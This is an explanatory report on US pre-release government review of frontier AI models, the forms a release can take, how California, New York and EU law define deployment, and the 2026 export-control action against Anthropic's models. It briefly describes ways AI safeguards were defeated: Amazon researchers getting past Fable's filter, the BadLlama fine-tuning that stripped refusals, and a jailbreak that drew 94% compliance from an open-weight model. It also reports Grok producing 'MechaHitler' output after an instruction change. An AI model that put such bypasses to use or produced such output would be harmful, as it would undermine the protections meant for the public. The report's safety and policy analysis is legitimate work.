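# Federal pre-release review of AI models, and what it means to release a model

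## Models, products and government review

In federal pre-release review, United States government agencies examine an AI model before its developer makes it available to others. The current form of review dates from 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, a company can choose to give the government access to a very capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that can use the model before the public. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only if a statute already allows that.

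The order is mostly about hacking. It directs agencies to measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and a model that exceeds a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. Whether such a review can protect anyone depends on what officials examine, what they may do about it, and when. This section first describes the parts of an AI service, because different companies often control them.

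### One request, from the screen to the weights

Suppose an engineer at a water utility pastes some code into a chat window and asks whether an attacker could exploit it. The engineer is using a product, which combines a model with instructions, safeguards, tools and an interface. Software controlled by the product's builder first adds the earlier messages and standing instructions, such as to keep to software questions, then sends everything to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

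The company that runs a chat window may not own the model behind it. It may instead send users' requests through an API, a connection that lets outside software use a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider decides who gets an account and when to close it. A third company may connect the two. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that selected customers could use a model made by the developer Anthropic through Amazon's cloud platform.

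The request usually goes through a safeguard, a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. One common kind is a filter, a separate program that blocks incoming text if it looks like, for example, preparation for an attack. The provider decides how strict the filter is and can vary this by customer. In October 2026, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, with looser blocking for those who qualify, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The water engineer and a vetted security firm can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers.

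Behind the filter is the model itself, which consists largely of weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has many billions of them. The provider's computers convert the engineer's text into numbers and combine these with the weights in successive layers of arithmetic. The result is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. The computers add it to the existing text and repeat the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during this process. They also contain a safeguard, because developers train models to refuse certain requests.

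A second filter may check the model's answer before the API returns it to the product, which displays it. Sometimes the model's output is a command to open a file or run a program. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, then carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, and the process repeats. A model in such a loop works as an agent. The developer, the water utility or anyone else with an API account may build the scaffold.

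A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls therefore controls most of this chain. It can tighten a filter overnight or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, it loses that control, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter and train the refusals away. Safeguards can fail even on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier update in the same series, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, and described how developers stack several safeguards so that one failure does less damage.

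The difference between a model and a product matters to a reviewer, who has to choose which to test. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers frequently give the government's testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed. There is a sound reason to test these models, since a product's filters would not stop someone who stole the weights. But an alarming result from such a test overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the product. A reviewer who tests only the product and finds it safe still learns little about the model without its safeguards.

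### Five things a reviewer might be able to do

In ordinary use the word "review" covers several quite different powers.

The mildest form of government review is the right to be notified. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Officials would learn if a test had gone badly, but the reporting section gave them no power to stop development or release. One advantage was that the duty to report began when a company was developing such a model or showed an intent to, so nobody had to decide what counted as a release.

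In testing, officials try the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account. NIST reported that by May 2026 the government's testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Officials need a company's cooperation to test a model on its own servers, but not to test an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published that model in June 2026.

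A tester can also advise the developer. If CAISI's staff find a way past a filter and tell the developer how they did it, the developer may repair the filter, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST used the phrase "voluntary product improvements" for this when it announced its testing agreements.

A rule forbidding the release of an AI model without government approval would be licensing, or preclearance. American drug companies face such a rule, since they may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The June order does not create one for AI. Under its section 3(c), in the Federal Register text, the section may not be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing of new models. That provision does not limit any powers the government has under other laws.

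Finally, officials may order a withdrawal after a model is already in use. In June 2026, the same month as the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, as Straight Arrow News reported in *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic could comply because it held the weights, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

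The government combines these powers differently in other industries. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), drew a comparison with car safety, where the federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes what it learns and sets national standards. CAISI runs tests but has no binding standards to enforce. Still, officials' powers in one area can add weight to their requests in another. A company that has seen Commerce cut off a competitor's foreign customers has a reason to take "voluntary" advice seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggested that they consider the action against Anthropic partly for its effect on whether industry complies.

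### The agencies

The Commerce Department promotes American trade and industry and controls exports of sensitive technology. Within it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of models for dangerous abilities, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of services such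 as power and water. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across all of these agencies.

CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

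It is less clear who runs the centre than the organisation chart suggests. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage it jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. By October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials to work under the two men. The centre is also small. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and noted that it had no permanent director.

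CAISI also publishes less than it used to. At the end of June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). NIST's list of the centre's publications does include an entry on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai brought out in August. But outsiders can learn little about what the testers found in unreleased American models.

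### From the 2023 order to Mythos

Trump ended the duty to report test results when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Voluntary testing continued, although observers had expected the centre to turn from safety towards speeding up AI, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the centre within a month of Anthropic announcing its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. Trump first backed away from a proposed order on AI safety that Mythos had partly inspired,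 then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off policy.

Mythos had this effect because Anthropic reported using Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to find thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine simply by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.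 Anthropic said the model did nearly all of this without human steering. The claims were the company's own, but there is outside support for these three examples because the software's maintainers had already patched the flaws.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because attackers could use it to find and exploit the same software flaws that defenders could use it to find and fix. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Wider use of models this strong would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

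Whether Anthropic had released Mythos depended on what "release" meant. The company described the model as "unreleased". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic "didn't release" it, and in his next sentence that the company had made it available to a restricted set of partners. Cameron used the word in two senses in one sentence, referring to the release of a model that its maker considered too dangerous to release publicly. More than 50 organisations had access through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud platforms, and many had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic's own staff had also been using it.

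The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts offering a model through an API as a "model release", even if the developer keeps the weights private. The June order likewise describes companies as planning to "release" models to trusted partners. On that reading, a 30-day review of Mythos would have had to start well before 7 April. On the reading that Anthropic and Willison shared, the review could have waited until the model went on general sale, by which time dozens of companies would have used it for months. What counts as a release therefore has to be settled first. It is also unclear whether a pre-release review can work at all. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that under the voluntary design, major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the time may be too short to find the danger.

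## The forms of release, from trusted partners to downloadable weights

A developer has many options between keeping a model private and publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, arranges them on a scale from fully closed systems through staged access, hosted products, APIs and downloadable models to fully open systems. Solaiman used a scale because the usual choice between "open" and "closed" left out most of what companies did. Anyone writing a rule about release has to pick a point on such a scale, and lawmakers in different places have picked different points.

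A developer can also open some parts of an AI system and keep others closed. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides a system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: the computing hardware, the training data, the source code, the weights, the system prompt (a product's standing instructions to the model), the operational controls and records such as filters and logs, the application that users see, and the people who do the work. Anthropic, for example, publishes the system prompts of its Claude models but keeps the weights private. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not the training data or training code. The weights and the operational controls matter most for the timing of a review, because they determine whether the developer can reverse a release.

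### Six common forms

The table lists the forms roughly in order of how much leaves the developer's hands.

| Form | What the recipient can do | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few partners | Send requests from its own software, sometimes with looser filters | Who each partner is and what it asks | Yes, by closing a few accounts |
| Limited preview | The same, after an application or invitation | The same, though a cloud platform may hold some of the records | Yes |
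| Finished product | Type requests and use whatever tools the builder included | Requests, answers and activity in the interface | Yes, for everyone at once |
| General API | Write its own instructions, build a scaffold, sell a product | Requests and answers, but often not the end users | Yes, though customers' products stop working |
| API with further training | Also train a private version of the model | The training examples as well | Yes, including the private versions |
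| Downloadable weights | Run, copy, alter and republish the model | Almost nothing after the download | No |

In a partner programme, the developer chooses specific organisations, signs a contract with each and gives them accounts. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview this way. A partner's engineers can build a scaffold that has the model search their code all night, while the developer keeps the weights and, where its contracts allow, a log of the requests. Outside testers often get similar access. OpenAI, for example, worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers on GPT-4o, according to Nobel and colleagues. A tester and a partner may send identical requests through identical accounts and differ only in their purpose, but that difference matters in American state law.

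A limited preview gives the same kind of access to customers who apply. The developer knows these customers less well and, if they come through a cloud platform, may rely on that platform to check who they are.

A finished product can reach far more people, but it gives each of them less control over the model. Someone using a chat window can't delete the builder's standing instructions or connect the model to a tool that the builder left out. The builder can also change how the product behaves without changing the weights. In July 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". One line of instructions can do a lot of harm, but a company that runs its own product can also remove that line for every user at once.

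Partners can do more with a model than the public can through a chat window, even though the chat window comes later and gets more attention. A rule based on the number of users would start to apply when the public product launches, while a rule based on what a skilled user could do would start when partners get access.

A general API gives any customer with an account roughly what the partners had. The developer sees requests arriving from a customer's server, but may not know who typed them or what happens to the answers. It can end the customer's access by closing the account or withdrawing the model, but the customer keeps everything the model has already produced. That may include working attack code, or thousands of answers saved to train another model, a practice known as distillation.

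Some APIs also let customers train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might upload several thousand well-written discharge letters. The provider then adjusts the weights, or a small set of extra ones, until the model's answers resemble the letters. The hospital uses this private version through the API. The weights never leave the provider's servers, but the customer has changed the model, and the same procedure can weaken its refusals. The provider can screen the examples and test the new version before making it available.

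It isn't obvious who has modified the model in such a case. The European Commission explains how it reads the European Union's AI Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines say the answer depends on the facts of each case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The number of recipients and what they receive can also vary independently. The Commission's examples of release include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A bank that receives a model this way is a single, carefully chosen partner, yet it holds the weights. The contract may require the bank to delete them on request, but the developer has no sure way to check every backup. A rule that put all "partner access" in one category would not distinguish the bank from a partner that uses the model without holding the weights.

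### Why weights differ in kind

Weights are files that anyone can easily copy perfectly, so a developer that regrets publishing them can delete only its own upload. Nobel and colleagues point out that the developer can't patch the copies on other people's machines, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. If testers find a dangerous weakness in a hosted model, the provider can quickly fix it for every user. With published weights, the developer can only offer a corrected version, and the people it worries about most will keep the old one.

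Someone who downloads the weights can also bypass most of the safeguards, by leaving out the filters and training the model further to remove its refusals. The training uses examples of helpful answers to harmful requests. It takes far less computing than the original training because the model already has the knowledge and only the refusals have to be removed. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

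More recent measurements suggest that refusals in open weights can fail even without retraining. In September 2025, CAISI reported on R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round refusals, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. R1-0528 is now an old model, and the gap partly reflects how much effort each developer put into refusals.

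O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success with a different safeguard. They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data so that the model never learned the material. They then attacked the finished model, which had about seven billion weights, by training it on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text). It resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added at the end.

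The researchers reported that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, for instance by a search tool. Filtering also seems less promising for preventing hacking, the main concern of the June order, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing software. A developer could hardly remove that knowledge and still have a useful coding model.

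Licences offer a weaker form of control. According to Nobel and colleagues, Meta's Llama licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, and an accompanying policy lists prohibited uses. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model allows nearly anything, including distillation. Terms like Meta's may restrain a large company that worries about lawsuits, but neither licence gives the developer a technical means of stopping a criminal, who can run the model offline.

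Nobel and colleagues object to treating openness as a yes-or-no matter, and some of their reasons apply to weights. Anyone may download a very large model, but few people own the hardware to run it. Most would have to rent hardware from companies that could refuse suspicious customers. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers examine a model without its developer's permission, which may uncover dangers the developer missed or kept quiet about. Withholding weights may also do little to delay public access to similar capabilities. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

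These are good reasons not to assume that publishing weights is always reckless, but publication still can't be reversed. Even if a hardware company turns away a customer, it can't recall the weights, and a model that needs a data centre today may run on a cheaper machine in a few years.

The difference affects what a law can sensibly require. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety certifications and duties that continued after release. According to Nobel and colleagues, developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met these requirements, so the bill would in practice have kept them from publishing their models without explicitly banning publication. A review before publication avoids that problem because the developer still has full control of the model. It is also the last chance to act, because a decision to publish weights cannot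 be reversed.

### "Deploy" and "placing on the market"

California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or building into other software. The definition doesn't require a sale, a public launch or more than one outside user, and all six forms in the table can qualify.

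The one exception is that a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Without this exception, a company would have to publish its report before it could hire outside testers. But many partner programmes serve two purposes. A software company may use a new model to find flaws in its own code and also tell the developer how well the model performed. Whether the developer has deployed the model then depends on which purpose was primary, and the statute gives no test for deciding that. It also does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company would count.

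Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, which the statute defines by revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Officials get no waiting period to read the report, because the developer can publish it and open access at the same time. The statute does not define "release", so a company could arguably deploy a model in one month and list a later month as its release date.

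The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definition and its exception word for word. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York State. Before developing, deploying or operating a model there, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, which names the company, its owners and its contacts but need not include a safety assessment of the model. Illinois has since adopted a law that closely follows the California and New York definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

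The European Union's AI Act takes its terms for release from product law. "Placing on the market" means "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission lists many examples, including an API, a cloud service, a public download, a mobile app and a chatbot on a website. The list also includes some models that a company uses only internally.

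The European wording differs from the American in two important ways. Geography matters more, because access in the United States does not count as access on the Union market. The word "first" also means that a model can be placed on the market only once, so each model has a single placement date. The definitions contain no exception for evaluation, though a free test by a research institute might fall outside "commercial activity". These readings are the European Commission's own and do not bind the courts. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

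Some duties under the EU AI Act start before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. That may happen during training, months before anyone outside the company can use the model. In this respect the Act is closer to Biden's 2023 reporting rule than to SB 53.

### One model and four possible dates

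Suppose an American developer finishes a model large enough to be covered by all of these laws. On 15 March 2027 it gives access to ten American companies, including a bank in New York, which use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. On 15 April it opens an API to customers in the United States and Europe. On 15 May another firm launches a legal research product built on that API. On 15 September the developer posts the weights for anyone to download.

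| Legal text | Release date | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 March | 15 April, if the partners' primary purpose was to evaluate the model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 15 March | The same, or a later date if the model had no link to New York in March |
| EU AI Act | 15 April | 15 March with a partner in the Union; 15 May or 15 September if earlier access excluded Europe |
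| Executive Order 14409 | 15 March | A later date, if the ten companies did not count as "trusted partners" |

Under California law, the bank and the other nine companies are third parties using the model, so the transparency report is due by 15 March. If the developer had asked them only to probe the model for weaknesses, the report would not be due until the API opened. The legal research product does not require another report, because the duty to publish falls on the company that trained the model, which has already published one.

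Under EU rules, the March access does not count as a release if all of it took place in the United States. A single French partner would make the release date a month earlier. The Commission's examples do not settle whether access by an American partner with staff in Dublin would count.

Suppose the developer leaves Europe out of the API launch, but the legal research firm, an American company, sells its May product in Germany. On the European Commission's reading, the model then enters the Union market inside that product on 15 May, even though the developer sold nothing there itself. The developer is responsible for the model under the Act, even if it has no European office, unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the Union. If it has, the product firm takes on the duties of the model's provider.

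None of the four texts makes 15 September the release date unless it doesn't cover the earlier access, even though publishing the model that day is the only step in the example that nobody can undo. The European date has already passed, because it depends on when the model first reaches the market. California requires a report for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. In September the developer is publishing the same model it deployed in March, so it could reasonably argue that it owes no new report.

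Some legal duties still apply when the weights are posted. Posting them makes the model available to copy and modify, which API customers could not do, so it fits California's definition of deployment even if the model is no longer new. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer reviews risks when it decides to deploy, and that should cover the September decision. In Europe, providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk, and the European Commission confirms that the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to them. These are continuing duties on the developer, and they do not give an outside reviewer a new date on which to examine the model.

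The rules also do little once somebody alters the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller change was significant, but it would first have to find out who made it.

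### The order's 30 days

In the Federal Register text of the order, the 30 days for federal review end on the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets the model before the others. Many news reports instead describe the review as a period of up to 30 days before the model's public release, which comes later.

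In the example, a full 30-day review would begin on 13 February 2027 and end when the ten companies got access on 15 March. If the 30 days were counted back from the opening of the API instead, the review would begin on 16 March, when those companies, including a bank, had already been using the model for a day. The earlier date would also give officials some say in choosing the trusted partners, because the order allows developers to work with the government on that choice.

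Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that handed over a model two days before its partners got it would still meet the wording. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that handed over nothing would break no rule. Officials who review a model early may also examine a version that the public never gets, because the developer may keep changing the model while its partners use it.

The order defines neither "release" nor "trusted partners". Its clause on licensing lists "development, publication, release, or distribution" separately, which suggests that its drafters did not equate release with publication. Outside testers are probably not trusted partners, because the order describes partners as organisations that receive early access to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. But unlike California's law, the order has no exception for evaluation, so a developer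 and an agency could disagree in good faith about whether a testing contract had triggered the order's timing rules. Export law uses "release" in a different sense, to mean disclosing controlled technology to a foreign person.

A larger gap is that the timing clause, read literally, fits only cautious developers that start with a small group of partners. A company that opens an API to everyone or posts its weights on the first day never releases the model to "other trusted partners" as a separate step, so there is no date to count back from. Agencies could fill this gap by agreeing with each developer to count from the first outside access of any kind.

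## Whether access over the internet is a release

Offering a model through an API counts as deployment in California and as placing the model on the market in Europe, even though the weights stay on the provider's servers. American export law has its own concept of release, but for years officials advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different view of two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off.

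### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that American officials had taken part in weeks of red-teaming before Fable 5 launched. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

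Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). Anthropic called the technique narrow and later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

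On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

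The letter did not stop Americans in the United States from using the models, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A passport check at sign-up would not have been enough, because an API provider often can't see who is behind a customer's requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, warned that a company's foreign employees might unknowingly use Fable through a sales platform or coding tool that passed their requests to it.

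Anthropic's engineers and federal officials then met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable remained blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

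On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks" when he announced the withdrawal, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that the department had lacked the authority to act. The final letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included working with the government on standards for future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had sued over the order, noted that Lutnick gave no criteria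 for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or appeal.

### What the government had to show

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department doesn't publish these letters, and they take effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has regularly used them to require American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to get a licence for sales to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it covered every foreigner in the world and a product not previously under export restrictions.

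Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

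The department has not published its legal reasoning, but the letter implies an argument with the following steps:

- The models are technology, or some other item, that export law covers.
- Letting a foreign person use a model exports it or releases it to that person.
- One of the two provisions allows the department to require a licence for that export.
- Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos.

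The case for the first step is fairly good if "the models" means the weights. It is much harder to show that a user of the model receives the weights.

### Is the model controlled technology?

The 2018 Act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology. A model's weights fit this definition reasonably well, because nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

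Commerce had already tried to control model weights in January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added certain weights to the department's list of controlled items as entry 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the entry was still on the list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The administration formally deleted it on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so the list no longer has an entry for weights.

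That does not defeat the government's argument, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the export regulations, even one without its own entry. The argument has a different weakness, because the definition of technology refers to some other thing that the information helps to make or use. For example, a drawing of a turbine blade is technology because it helps someone make the blade. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The firm also considers it new for Commerce to treat a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item.

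Section 734.7 exempts software that is already widely disseminated, and this exemption might cover Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed analysis of the order, calls this plausible. Fable had hundreds of millions of potential users, but none of them had a copy. Anthropic could hardly argue both that its customers never received the model and that it had disseminated the model to them. The government has the opposite difficulty. If using Fable amounts to receiving it, then Anthropic had already given it to a large part of the public when the letter arrived, and the exemption looks more relevant. The exemption would be harder to apply to Mythos, which had only a small group of users. It fits open-weight models best, because their developers give the software itself to anyone who wants it.

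### Does using a model release it?

Export law covers some transfers to foreigners inside the United States, which it calls deemed exports. If a Texas chip company shows controlled design documents to a Brazilian engineer in its Austin office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, even though the documents never leave the building. This is a deemed export under section 734.13(b) only if the company released "technology" or source code to the engineer. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read.

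The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, explained in a 2016 rule that a release requires a foreign person to learn something about the technology itself. Seeing an item briefly is therefore not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. Harvard Law Review applies this to a Fable user, who types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design. It concludes that calling this exchange a release is "a considerable stretch".

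The department can rely on a simpler definition when the user is abroad. Its letter covered sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But when a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, only the answer crosses the border. BIS had considered similar cases in advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the bureau does not treat remote access to software as an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

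The opinions are only advice about older kinds of software, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has since qualified them. It warned that giving someone access to advanced chips to train an AI model may need a licence. This helps the government because it shows that remote access was not always free of export controls. But the guidance concerned the use of controlled chips, and it applied when a company knew that the resulting model would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. Anthropic's customers were using a finished model, and Lutnick made no such finding about them.

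In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items that the export regulations cover. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take it as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. The House would have had little reason to grant a power that everyone thought BIS already had. But the bill is only moderate evidence, because one chamber's vote in 2026 can't change the meaning of a 2018 statute, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

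The bureau's later conduct also supports this view, though less strongly. In November it issued a rule that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip sales. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The requirement also applies if somebody later puts chips already delivered to that use, and data centres that already serve such companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule therefore restricts some remote services through controls on the chips that run them, without declaring remote use to be an export.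 If the bureau had been confident that using a computer remotely was an export, it could have written a simpler rule.

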